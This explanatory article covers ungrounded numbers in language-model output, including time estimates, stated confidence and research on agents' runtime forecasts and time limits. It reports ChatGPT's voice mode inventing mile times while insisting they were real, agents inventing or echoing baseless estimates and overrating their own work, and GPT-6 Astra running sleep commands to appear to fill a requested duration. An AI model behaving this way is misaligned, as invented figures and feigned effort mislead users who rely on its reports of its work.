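# Ungrounded numbers in language model output: time estimates, stated confidence and calibration training

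## What makes a number in a model's answer ungrounded?

A language model, such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a text continues. Its answers often contain specific numbers, such as a duration, a price or a percentage of certainty. A number is ungrounded when it isn't based on a record, a source or a calculation, even though it is worded the same way as one that is. Time estimates are the clearest examples because anyone with a clock can check them.

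One such case became widely known in April 2026. A comedian who posts on TikTok as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile, then told it to stop only seconds later. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*, the model reported a time of over ten minutes. When Husk objected, it replied, "I promise I'm giving you the real time." Husk then told it that it could admit to being unable to time him, but it still answered ten minutes.

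Laurie Segall, the host of the podcast *Mostly Human*, showed the clip to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman called the fault a "known issue" and said the voice model did not have the tools to start a timer. He added that it might take another year before something like that worked well. Husk then played Altman's reply to ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year Before ChatGPT Can Start a Timer*, ChatGPT's response was that Altman was talking about other voice models. Husk asked it to time a second mile, said almost immediately that the run was finished, and got a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

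Both figures are believable mile times for an amateur. They fit the request but have no relation to what happened after it. The request was not unusual. TechRadar's *OpenAI really helped me finish my to-do list* recommended asking the voice mode to start a 20-minute timer for clearing out a drawer, with a spoken prompt every five minutes.

At the end of October 2026, it was unclear whether OpenAI had repaired the fault. On 8 July the company introduced a new voice model, GPT-Live, which processes sound continuously and can use tools while it talks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) claims "a better sense of time" for the model but does not mention a timer. Husk tried it the same day, but on a different task. Dellinger's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* (2026) reports that it found two letter Es in "seventeen", which has four. An update, GPT-Live-1.1, followed in October. The entries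 in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* from mid-August to the end of October announce plugins for voice conversations and better awareness of the user's local time, but no timer. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, does not list one either. Access to the local time does not let a model time a run unless it also has a record of when the run began. Users could still select the previous voice mode in their settings at the end of October.

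The clip is weak evidence about the best models of its day. The software developer Willison (2026), who had early access to GPT-Live, noted that the previous voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model whose knowledge ended some time in 2024. Husk's videos have drawn more than 15 million likes on TikTok, and according to Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026), his audience draws the broadest possible conclusion from a very narrow failure. That criticism is fair, but the clip is still useful because the true duration was obvious to everyone who watched, which is rarely the case when a model gives a figure.

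### How a model arrives at a figure

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that may be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of a hundred tokens takes roughly a hundred runs. Speech models can work similarly on small pieces of sound.

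A language model produces a finish time the way it produces any other phrase, by continuing the text with likely words. After the words "your time was", a number is likely to come next, and in a conversation about a mile run, some numbers are likelier than others. No step in this process measures time. A clock reading can get into the text only if the software writes it there or the model has a tool. A tool is a program that the model can start by writing a request, and the software then adds the result to the text. Older phone assistants can run timers because they pass the request to the phone's own clock.

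The previous voice mode's design was a further obstacle. OpenAI said it worked in turns and had to wait for the user to stop speaking before it responded. Such a system has no process to count seconds between turns unless engineers build one. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026) makes the same point about voice models in general, saying that a timer requires system design beyond generating language.

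The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make that token more probable. Race results, project schedules and delivery times are common in such text, so a pretrained model reproduces quite well which durations people write down in which circumstances, but pretraining gives it no information about one particular run on one particular afternoon.

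Later training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers typically start with example conversations that show the kind of reply they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The scores may come from people who compare two answers, a second model that imitates such comparisons, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Neither stage gives the model a clock, but both can affect whether a model without one calls an available tool, declines to answer, or produces a figure.

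Altman's explanation, the missing tool, accounts for the lack of a measurement but not for why the model gave a time instead of declining, as Landymore also objected. Tech Newsday attributed the behaviour to hallucination, which is plausible but false content, and to sycophancy, a tendency to give users the answers they want to hear. CzechCrunch's *Baví miliony lidí tím, jak zesměšňuje AI* similarly explains that developers train models to seem helpful, so the models rarely respond that they cannot do something. This is plausible, but neither outlet cites an experiment that would separate these causes in the timer case.

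### Grounded and ungrounded numbers

A number in a model's answer is ungrounded if it isn't based on anything the model had access to, such as a clock reading, a record, a source or a calculation. The wording doesn't show whether a number is grounded. A model can write "7 minutes and 42 seconds", which looks like a stopwatch reading, without having measured the time.

One test is whether the figure would have changed if the facts had been different. If Husk had really run the mile in nine minutes, a stopwatch would have shown nine minutes. According to Altman, the voice model had no way to tie its answer to the run, so it might have reported ten minutes, seven, or, by chance, nine.

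Numbers that a model recalls from memory can be grounded to different degrees. When a model gives the height of Mont Blanc as about 4,800 metres, it is reproducing a figure that many texts agree on and that originally came from surveys. The figure has a basis, although the model cannot show where it came from. Asked about an obscure peak, the same model may give a height in the same tone with no record behind it. A reader who needs to rely on a remembered figure therefore has good reason to ask for the source.

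A calculated number is grounded only to the extent that its inputs have a basis. Suppose a model estimates that a small website will cost $7,200, because the job will take 12 working days at $600 a day. The multiplication is correct, but if the 12 days and the $600 have no source, neither does the total. Showing the arithmetic then only makes the total look better founded than it is.

### Four kinds of number

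The figures in a model's answers differ in what they are about, and hence in what would ground them.

| Kind of number | Example | What could ground it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported measurement | "Your mile took 7 minutes and 42 seconds." | Clock readings at the start and the end |
| Forecast of the model's own work | "I will have this fixed in about 15 minutes." | A log of how long the model took over similar jobs |
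| Estimate of something in the world | "A team of three would need two to three weeks to build this." | Records of comparable projects, or a published source |
| Stated confidence | "I am 90% sure that this line causes the crash." | A record of how often such claims proved right |

A measurement describes something that has already happened, so a correct value exists when the model answers. If no measurement took place, the report is false because it presents the figure as measured, even if the figure happens to be close. This also applies to a retrospective estimate, in which a model says how long its work took after finishing it. "That took me 40 minutes" sounds like a clock reading, but without access to a clock the model is guessing.

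A forecast has no correct value yet, so nobody can reasonably demand certainty, but one can ask what it is based on. Forecasts of how long the model's own work will take, or runtime forecasts, are easy to confuse with estimates of how long a person would take. If a model answers a request for software with "This will take two to three weeks", the figure may refer to the model's own work or to a human programmer's, and the two durations can differ greatly. Often the sentence doesn't make clear which is meant, and a reader who wants to plan around the figure has to ask.

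Stated confidence is how sure a model says it is, in a percentage, a range or words. Unlike the other three, it describes another claim. In the mile-timer conversations, the model gave a finish time and then said "I definitely have a time capability". It had no more basis for the assurance than for the time. The basis for a percentage such as 90% is less obvious. A model seldom has a record of its past claims, but its internal computations might still differ between questions it tends to get right and those it tends to get wrong. Only measurement can establish whether they do, and whether the stated percentage reflects the difference.

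### Accuracy, grounding and calibration

People often mix up three properties when they call a number "made up", "way off" or "overconfident". Accuracy is how close the number is to the truth. Grounding concerns where the number came from. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. One can judge accuracy from a single case once the outcome is known, but judging calibration requires many cases.

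A coding agent shows how they can differ. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools. The harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is the software that runs the agent and gives it those tools. In a hypothetical case, ten users each ask a coding agent to fix a bug, and each is told it will take "about 15 minutes". The fixes actually take 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 14, 20, 35, 60 and 150 minutes.

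The agent gave all ten users the same forecast, which did not depend on anything in the job. It was accurate for the user whose repair took 14 minutes only by luck. That user may well conclude that the agent is good at forecasting, but the result is no reason to trust the next forecast.

"About 15 minutes" is neither well nor badly calibrated because it states no probability. Judging its accuracy requires deciding what range "about" covers. If it means 10 to 20 minutes, the estimate was right for two repairs out of ten, and an agent that had added "I am 80% sure" would have been badly overconfident.

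Suppose the agent instead tells every user that the repair will take between one minute and two hours, and that it is 90% sure. Nine of the ten repairs fall within that range, so the stated confidence is exactly right on this small sample. The wide range also reflects how uncertain repair times are. But it helps little in deciding whether to wait at the desk or go to lunch, because it is the same for the two-minute repair as for the one that took two and a half hours. Training could teach an agent that this range suits repairs in general, and the agent could then give it without looking at the program.

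Now suppose the harness keeps a log, and the agent finds that eight earlier repairs to the same part of the program took between 11 and 22 minutes. "About 15 minutes" is now a grounded number. If a download stalls and the repair takes 50 minutes, the forecast was inaccurate but still reasonable. A user who wants to know where the 15 minutes came from can open the log and see that none of the eight earlier repairs had to wait for a download.

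## How accurate are models about how long their own work takes?

Agents usually overestimate how long their work will take. In a large test from October 2026, three leading agents' forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. The same agents were much more accurate when asked afterwards how long a finished job had taken, mainly because the record of their work contained clock readings. Without those readings, their answers were far less accurate.

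### What a model can know about its own runtime

An agent's runtime includes the time spent generating tokens, which depends on how many there are and how fast the hardware produces them. It also includes the time its tools take, for example to test a program or load a web page. Network delays and busy data centres can add more time.

A model has little information about how long its own work takes. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), its training text contains many human task durations and the software can give it the current time, but it has no access to its own generation speed or to the time that has passed since it began to write.

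Often the software gives the model only a date. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's website and mobile apps include the current date in the instructions they give the model at the start of every conversation, but these instructions are not included when developers use Anthropic's API.

The same model can also generate text at different speeds, depending on the hardware and service. Garikaparthi gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Developers also sell the same model at different speeds. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than usual, at up to 750 tokens per second, on hardware from Cerebras. A 6,000-token answer takes 8 seconds at 750 tokens per second, but the same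 answer would take almost two minutes at a fourteenth of that speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* describes a similar service for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from the same model. The developer's program can read which speed applied, but only in the usage data returned with the response, after the model has finished writing. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises a more consistent speed than standard processing "even during peak demand", which implies that the standard speed varies with demand.

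To estimate how long a task will take, even a model that knows its speed has to predict what it will do and how much it will write. An agent debugging a program may find the fault at once, or it may try four repairs and run the tests after each one.

### Tests on short tasks

Garikaparthi tested two OpenAI models that newer ones have replaced, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and two small models that anyone can download, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B. The 68 tasks included programs, summaries, puzzles and stories, and answers took 1 to 90 seconds, depending on the task and the model. Garikaparthi asked the model to estimate how many seconds it would take, then had it do the task and measured the time from the request to the complete response.

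The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The other two models tested, both open, tended to underestimate, with medians of 0.55 times the actual duration for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B. In the abstract, Garikaparthi writes that estimates overshoot by 4 to 7 times but doesn't mention that this applies only to the two commercial models.

GPT-5's estimates rose somewhat with the true durations, with a correlation of 0.55 (0 means no relationship, and 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line). GPT-4o's correlation was 0.35, and neither open model's was significant.

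The errors changed with how much a model reasoned before answering. GPT-5 overestimated by a median factor of 7.8 at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 at its highest. Garikaparthi attributes the smaller error to longer runs, which came closer to GPT-5's estimates, rather than to better forecasting. Qwen3-8B wrote three to five times as many tokens with its reasoning mode on, but its estimates did not allow for the additional reasoning, and its median estimate fell from 0.78 to 0.59 times the actual duration.

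In the second experiment, the models only had to choose which of two tasks would take them longer. They were almost always right on random pairs, since the durations often differed by a factor of two to four. Garikaparthi then assembled 26 harder pairs. In 11 of these, the task labelled more difficult was faster, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of the 11. Random guessing would get 2 or fewer right about 3% of the time.

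This result suggests that GPT-5 judged duration by apparent difficulty, but the sample is small. The other three models got 5 or 6 of the 11 pairs right, about what guessing would produce. If all four had guessed, the chance of at least one scoring as low as GPT-5 would be about one in eight. In four of the pairs, the two durations were less than a second apart, and Garikaparthi settled one of those pairs by a majority vote over repeated runs. Apparent difficulty is often a useful guide to duration, as the random pairs showed, but Garikaparthi chose these 11 pairs because it was misleading there.

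In the third experiment, the models estimated afterwards how long their tasks had taken, again without any time information. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. OLMo3-7B came close, estimating 30 seconds for tasks that had taken 27, but Garikaparthi thinks this was probably a coincidence because its estimates did not vary with the real durations.

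GPT-5 and GPT-4o also worked as agents on six multi-step jobs, such as building a web page or cleaning up old code. GPT-5 finished every job within 75 seconds, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times the actual duration. Garikaparthi summarises the errors in this experiment as 5 to 10 times, which fits most of GPT-5's runs but few of GPT-4o's. Four of GPT-4o's runs lasted about ten minutes, and its forecasts for them were 0.4 to 2 times the actual duration. The lengths of those four runs were within seven seconds of each other, so a time limit probably stopped them. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that each had taken about half a minute or less.

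### Forecasts by current agents

Most of these tasks took seconds, but people now give agents work that takes minutes or hours. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, programming, slide editing, desktop computer use and automated research. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at the highest reasoning setting.

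Each agent received the task with the question "How long will it take you to complete this task" and had to answer in minutes. It then did the task in a separate session with no time limit, while a timer ran outside its working environment. In a single session, an agent that had just estimated 20 minutes might work longer or shorter to match.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
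| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median runtime | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Share of forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Typical miss | 2.6 times | 2.9 times | 3.8 times |
| Average ratio of forecast to runtime | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 3 |
| Slope | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

The typical miss weights overestimates and underestimates equally. For a job that takes 10 minutes, forecasts of 20 minutes and 5 minutes are both wrong by a factor of 2. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko calculate the typical miss as the geometric mean of these factors over all tasks. For example, the geometric mean of 2 and 8 is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4.

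The average ratio in the table shows whether a model tends to overestimate or underestimate. Fable's forecasts were 1.3 times too high on average, but a typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6, because many of its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in the average. Shortening all of Fable's forecasts slightly would not correct these errors. Sol's errors are more consistent, so dividing its forecasts by three would remove the general overestimate, though not the scatter around it.

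All three agents had the same median forecast, although Sol typically finished in less than half the time Fable needed. This suggests that the forecasts depend more on the task than on which agent does it.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit the equation log F = α + β log T + ε, where F is the forecast, T is the runtime, α reflects a general tendency to guess high or low, and ε is the remaining error for each task. The slope, β, shows how strongly the forecasts rise with the runtime. If one job takes ten times as long as another, its fitted forecast is 10^β times as long.

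Suppose one job takes 5 minutes and another takes 50. An agent that forecasts 15 and 150 minutes has a slope of 1, because its forecast also grows tenfold, even though both forecasts are three times the actual time. An agent that forecasts 60 minutes for both has a slope of 0. With a slope of 0.24, the forecasts might be 60 and 104 minutes, so the agent would predict less than twice the time for a job that takes ten times as long.

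By this measure the current agents do well. At a slope of 0.89, a job that takes ten times as long gets a forecast nearly eight times as long. The 95% confidence intervals for the slope are 0.78 to 0.99 for Fable, 0.78 to 1.01 for Sol and 0.97 to 1.29 for Astra. The forecasts therefore track job length, which makes them better than a stock phrase repeated for every request, but they are still too inaccurate for planning an afternoon.

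Some of the error is unavoidable, because each agent did each task only once and a second run could have taken a different time for reasons no forecaster could foresee. The runs also went through several services, whose speeds may have differed. The figures come from only three agents, and a lower reasoning setting could change both the forecasts and the runtimes.

The average overestimate also depends on the choice of tasks. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a post from an earlier stage of the project, reported that Fable 5's forecasts were on average 3 times too high and Sol's 7 times too high, with the largest errors on short tasks. Two sets of exam questions made up a third of the tasks in that version and less than a quarter in the later one. The smaller share of short questions probably explains part of the drop in Sol's average from 7 to 3, although the project also replaced other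 tasks.

Unlike agents, people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. Agents don't overestimate every resource, however. In a reply to a reader of *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, one of its authors mentioned a study of agents' budgets that had reached the opposite conclusion. Forecasting is also a different skill from keeping to a schedule, since Astra can work for close to a requested time even though it is often wrong about how long a task needs.

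### Why an earlier test found nearly flat guesses

Before building the full suite, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran preliminary studies on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a finished program and its documentation and has to write a new version from scratch without internet access. The first two agents were Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each had to state a time estimate in minutes as its first line of output and then do the work.

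Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to guess around an hour and a half, almost regardless of the program. The slopes were only 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 still looked much more accurate, with 64% of its forecasts within a factor of 1.5 of the real runtime, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. This was because Opus 4.8 happened to work for 85 minutes on average, close to its usual guess, while GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes.

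The ProgramBench results most likely differ from those on the full suite because all ProgramBench tasks are of one kind. An agent could forecast 2 minutes for every exam question, 15 minutes for every slide edit and 90 minutes for every program. Its forecasts would rise with runtime across a mixed set of tasks, because exam questions are usually quicker than programs, but they would not vary at all among the programs. An agent could therefore produce a slope near 1 on the mixed suite by recognising the type of task, even if it had little ability to predict which of two similar tasks would take longer.

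The range of runtimes also affects the slope. GPT-5.5's runs on ProgramBench lasted 5 to 38 minutes, while the wider suite goes from short questions to work that can take hours. When the true durations are close together, chance differences between runs hide more of the relationship and push the fitted slope towards zero. The agents and the procedure also changed between the two studies, so newer models may account for some of the improvement. Calculating the slope separately for each type of task, with the same agents, would show how much.

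A later round on ProgramBench tested whether the agents' forecasts were wrong because they had too little information about the programs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made forecasts in separate sessions with three levels of information: the task description alone, the description and documentation, and both plus a working environment where they could try the program. More information did not consistently reduce the errors, and it led Sol to predict longer times.

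Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of the program's complexity, while Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes. Sol's tendency to stop early would therefore have predicted its runtime on these tasks better than the program's complexity.

An agent normally stops when it judges its work finished, and that judgment can be badly wrong. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to score their own programs from 0 to 100 without seeing the official tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average, while Opus 5 mostly underrated its own. But when Opus 5 and Sol rebuilt the software behind the programming language PHP, both gave themselves about 70, and their actual scores were 7 and 14.5. An agent that misjudges how much work remains may stop much earlier, or continue much longer, than an informed forecaster would expect.

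### Estimates after the work is done

After finishing a task, an agent may be able to look up or reconstruct how long it took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko selected 23 finished runs for each agent: ten graduate-level science questions, ten attempts to reproduce published computational results, and three command-line tasks. They asked each agent how long its runs had taken, giving it progressively less information across five conditions and collecting two answers per run in each condition.

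| Condition | What the agent had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The finished session, its usual tools and a tool that returned the elapsed time | Almost exact |
| Native | The finished session and its usual tools | Estimates close to the runtime |
| Context-only | The finished session, with all tools switched off | Little change |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the session's log, without tools | Little change |
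| Scrubbed | The rebuilt transcript without timestamps or other time cues | Typical miss of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra |

The large change came in the last condition, which removed the time cues. With the cues, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07, or about four minutes on a 60-minute run. Without them, Sol's typical miss grew fivefold, Astra's 2.5-fold and Fable's almost twofold.

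An agent's work normally produces these time cues. A testing program may print "Finished in 2.34s", a file listing shows when each file last changed, and many logs include timestamps. An agent can estimate how much time has passed by comparing an early file listing with a late one. Many agents in the study searched their own transcripts for such cues, so their retrospective estimates were grounded, unlike the mile times that ChatGPT's voice mode gave Husk.

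The science questions account for most of Sol's and Astra's error in the scrubbed condition. Without them, the typical misses were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. One possible reason is that a longer job leaves more traces, even without timestamps. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events in a transcript correlated with runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own reports correlated slightly less, at 0.86 and 0.48, so counting events would have ranked the runs about as well as asking the agent.

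When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko scrubbed the transcripts, they removed the model's encrypted reasoning along with the time cues. The transcripts in the replay condition still contained that reasoning, so some of the increase in error may come from losing it. The reasoning could have given the agent an idea of how much thinking it had done.

The agents also differed in how often they gave a figure. In the scrubbed condition, Astra's first reply contained no number in 29 of 46 cases, and Fable's contained none in 8. The researchers then asked once more for a best estimate. Sol gave a number every time, and its typical error was the largest. A user who saw only Sol's figures could not have told that the figures no longer had a basis.

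A second agent's agreement is weak evidence that a time estimate is right. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* describes a case from AI Village, a project in which several agents work together on computers. One agent claimed to have worked for more than 80 minutes when 74 had passed. Another confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third adopted it. Agents that had seen another's estimate generally gave one within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in similar cases where they hadn't seen one.

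### Human durations, apparent difficulty and the missing clock

Models may make these errors because they repeat human durations from their training text, judge a task's length by how difficult it looks, or have no clock.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol give longer time estimates for a human than for themselves, so they don't simply repeat human durations. In 4,100 fresh sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them how long the same task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. A small change in wording, replacing "complete" with "finish", changed the estimates by only about 10%.

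This rules out plain copying of human durations, but the models may still start from them. Neither model estimated that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, but on long tasks the estimated advantage grew to about tenfold. That pattern fits a model that shortens the human duration only when the task seems large. Estimating this way would also explain why the earlier tests found the largest overestimates on short tasks. In one extreme case, Fable estimated that rebuilding a program called LuaJIT would take it 480 minutes and would take a human 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work. When explaining the human figures, the models sometimes named the person who originally wrote the program.

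The apparent difficulty of the task explains other results better. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that Sol and Fable gave much the same forecasts in Codex and in Claude Code, even though GPT models took about 2.5 times as many turns (rounds of the model writing and the harness responding) in Claude Code. An agent that predicted its own behaviour should have allowed for this difference. When Fable explained its estimates for its own work, it listed the technical steps of the job and did not mention being an AI. The forecasts seem to be based on the job, with little adjustment for who does it or in which harness.

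The lack of a clock explains the retrospective errors well, since they were small with clock readings and large without them. It explains the forecasting errors less well. The agents in AgentTime could look up the time through their tools, but their forecasts were still off by a factor of about three, because the current time doesn't show how long the next job will take. To estimate that, an agent would need a record of earlier jobs, preferably run in the same harness and at the same speed.

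The evidence thus favours the view that models forecast from the task description, and that the lack of a clock is a separate problem once the work has begun. It cannot show whether a model starts from remembered human durations or from a judgement of difficulty. Tasks that look harder usually also take people longer, so both explanations predict almost the same figures. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also leave open how the agents learned what they do know about time, which may come from typical tool durations in the training data or from the agents' assumptions about their own generation speed.

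Varying the speed would help separate these. One could run Sol on OpenAI's standard and Ultrafast services, tell it the speed in tokens per second each time, and see whether its forecast changes with the runtime. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* lists such tests among its ideas for further work.

Garikaparthi tried a simpler form of feedback, telling GPT-5 after five tasks how far off it had been on one of them and then asking it to estimate five new tasks. Its average overestimate fell from a factor of 13.2 to 2.3, but the new tasks may have suited its guesses better. Estimates for individual tasks were still off by a factor of two to four. Garikaparthi advises developers to keep a log of how long each type of task has taken and to use it for scheduling instead of relying on a model's own estimates.

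## Do models act on time limits and elapsed time?

Some models act on time limits and elapsed time if they can read a clock. Stating a duration and acting on one are separate abilities. An agent can forecast that a task will take 20 minutes and finish in five, or give no forecast and still stop on time when a user asks for 20 minutes of work. Agents differ far more in how well they keep to a requested time than in how well they forecast.

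### Working for a requested time

AgentTime, the suite used for the forecasts in the previous section, also tests how agents respond to requested durations. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ended each task with the instruction "Please work on this task for a full", followed by a number of minutes or hours. The agent was meant to complete the task as well as it could in that time. Each agent attempted all 222 tasks three times, in fresh sessions with different requested durations. Each duration was usually four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, so an agent might have too little time in one run and far too much in another. The requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours. Every agent could check a clock, and runs could continue past the requested time, but a hidden cutoff ended any that reached twice the task's longest requested duration.

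| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the request | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Ended too early | 3% | 13% | 55% |
| Ended too late | 34% | 48% | 41% |
| Typical miss | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Increase in runtime for a request 16 times longer | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |

The 5% band is strict for short requests, since it allows a 75-second job less than four seconds either way. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest request. Sol was late on 91% of the shortest requests but on time for 64% of the longest.

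Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the requested time. It overran 79% of the shortest requested times and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after using less than a third of the time. The requested time had much more effect on open-ended work, such as improving an algorithm, where there is always more to do. On one such task, Fable stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when the requested times were 10, 40 and 150 minutes, respectively.

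Because Fable ran in Claude Code and the other two in Codex, the harness could have caused the difference. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Out of 98 comparable runs, Fable ended 5 on time in Claude Code and 1 in Codex, while Astra ended 60 on time in Codex and 26 in Claude Code. The fitted slopes imply that requesting a time 16 times longer would lengthen Astra's runs about 13-fold in Codex and 9-fold in Claude Code, but Fable's less than twofold in either. The harness therefore had some effect, but the model had a much larger one. The swapped runs also went through a different service, which may explain some of the drop in Astra's on-time runs.

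In its transcripts, Fable read the clock correctly but started counting too late. It did most of its reasoning before it first checked the time, then counted the requested period from that check. In one Codex run, a chemistry question came with a requested time of 75 seconds. Fable reasoned for ten minutes before checking the clock, which it said would help it "pace this against the 1.25-minute window". It answered after 15 minutes.

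### Ending on time without working

An agent can also end on time by waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of on-time runs on tasks that involved more than answering a question. They counted an agent as working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or if a job it needed was still running. Astra was working in only 11 of its 49 on-time runs. In 24 others it re-checked earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command, which makes a program pause for a set time. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 on-time runs. Fable had only 4 on-time runs and was working in all of them.

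Re-checking can be useful, so those 24 runs were not necessarily wasted. Sleeping is harder to defend when a user has asked for an hour of effort, but an agent that finishes the task after ten minutes has to either return early and disobey the request, look for improvements that may not exist, or wait. A user would usually be better off with an early answer and a note that the work is done.

The score was the same at the longest and shortest time requests for nearly two thirds of tasks, and it was higher at the longest for about a quarter. Many of the tasks are questions with one right answer, so more time doesn't help once the agent has found it. On some tasks, though, stopping early lowered the score. Fable scored 36% on one computer-use task with a 15-minute request and 100% with a 60-minute one.

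Some tasks require an agent to wait. Microsoft gives the example of concert tickets that have not yet gone on sale. According to Microsoft, current agents tend to keep refreshing the page or give up after a few attempts, when they should wait and act once the page changes.

### How a time limit changes the work

Unlike a requested duration, a time limit allows an agent to stop early. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks with no pass mark, such as designing an aircraft, under different time limits. The full limit was 4 to 18 hours, and the shortest was 1/128 of that. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all of every limit, while Claude Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% and Claude Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75%.

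Fable 5.2's steady share in OWE-Bench looks very different from Fable 5.1's weak response to requests in AgentTime. The newer model may be better at planning around time, but the tasks also differ. OWE-Bench's tasks are all open-ended, and Fable 5.1 followed requests most closely on that kind of work.

A time limit can affect the quality of an agent's work even if the agent never reaches it. When Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for the aircraft design instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, Opus often stopped after about an hour. The limit apparently influences how thorough Opus is, so a user who picks one casually may unintentionally change how carefully it works. By contrast, the open model GLM-5.3 worked the same hours on this task and scored the same whether its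 limit was eight hours or sixteen.

### Deadlines in minutes and in turns

A deadline in minutes is much harder for a model to use without a clock. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) gave two copies of a model 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate the salary, start date and other terms of a job offer. The software deducted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words per minute, and the instructions included this rule.

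GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when it was told the time limit only once, at the start. It reached a deal in 32% when every message included the seconds remaining, and in 98% to 100% when the limit was five to nine turns instead of an amount of time.

The model could negotiate under a limit. When it knew it had six turns, it reached a deal in 98% of cases, and the timed negotiations without a countdown averaged 6.7 turns. Sehgal and colleagues caution that the two conditions are not matched, because long messages use up time but not turns. Still, a model can count turns in the conversation but has to estimate seconds.

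The missing countdown explains only part of the failure. Reminding the model at every turn that the deadline was approaching, without saying how much time was left, produced more deals than the countdown did. The model apparently needed a prompt to start making concessions, and a plain call for urgency worked better than the number of seconds left. Repeating the original time limit at every turn helped much less.

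Sehgal and colleagues also told three models to work out the elapsed time themselves before each move.

| Model | Limit stated once | Model tracks the time itself | Countdown at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

The speaking-time rule gave the models some basis for their running estimates. Whether tracking time helped depended on the model, and it could make GPT-5-mini do worse. In a version without the speaking-time deduction, GPT-5-mini closed 98% of deals within 240 seconds when it was only told the limit, but 21% when it had to track the time. These are all older models, and some others in the study closed too few deals under any condition to show whether time was the problem.

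### Noticing that information has gone stale

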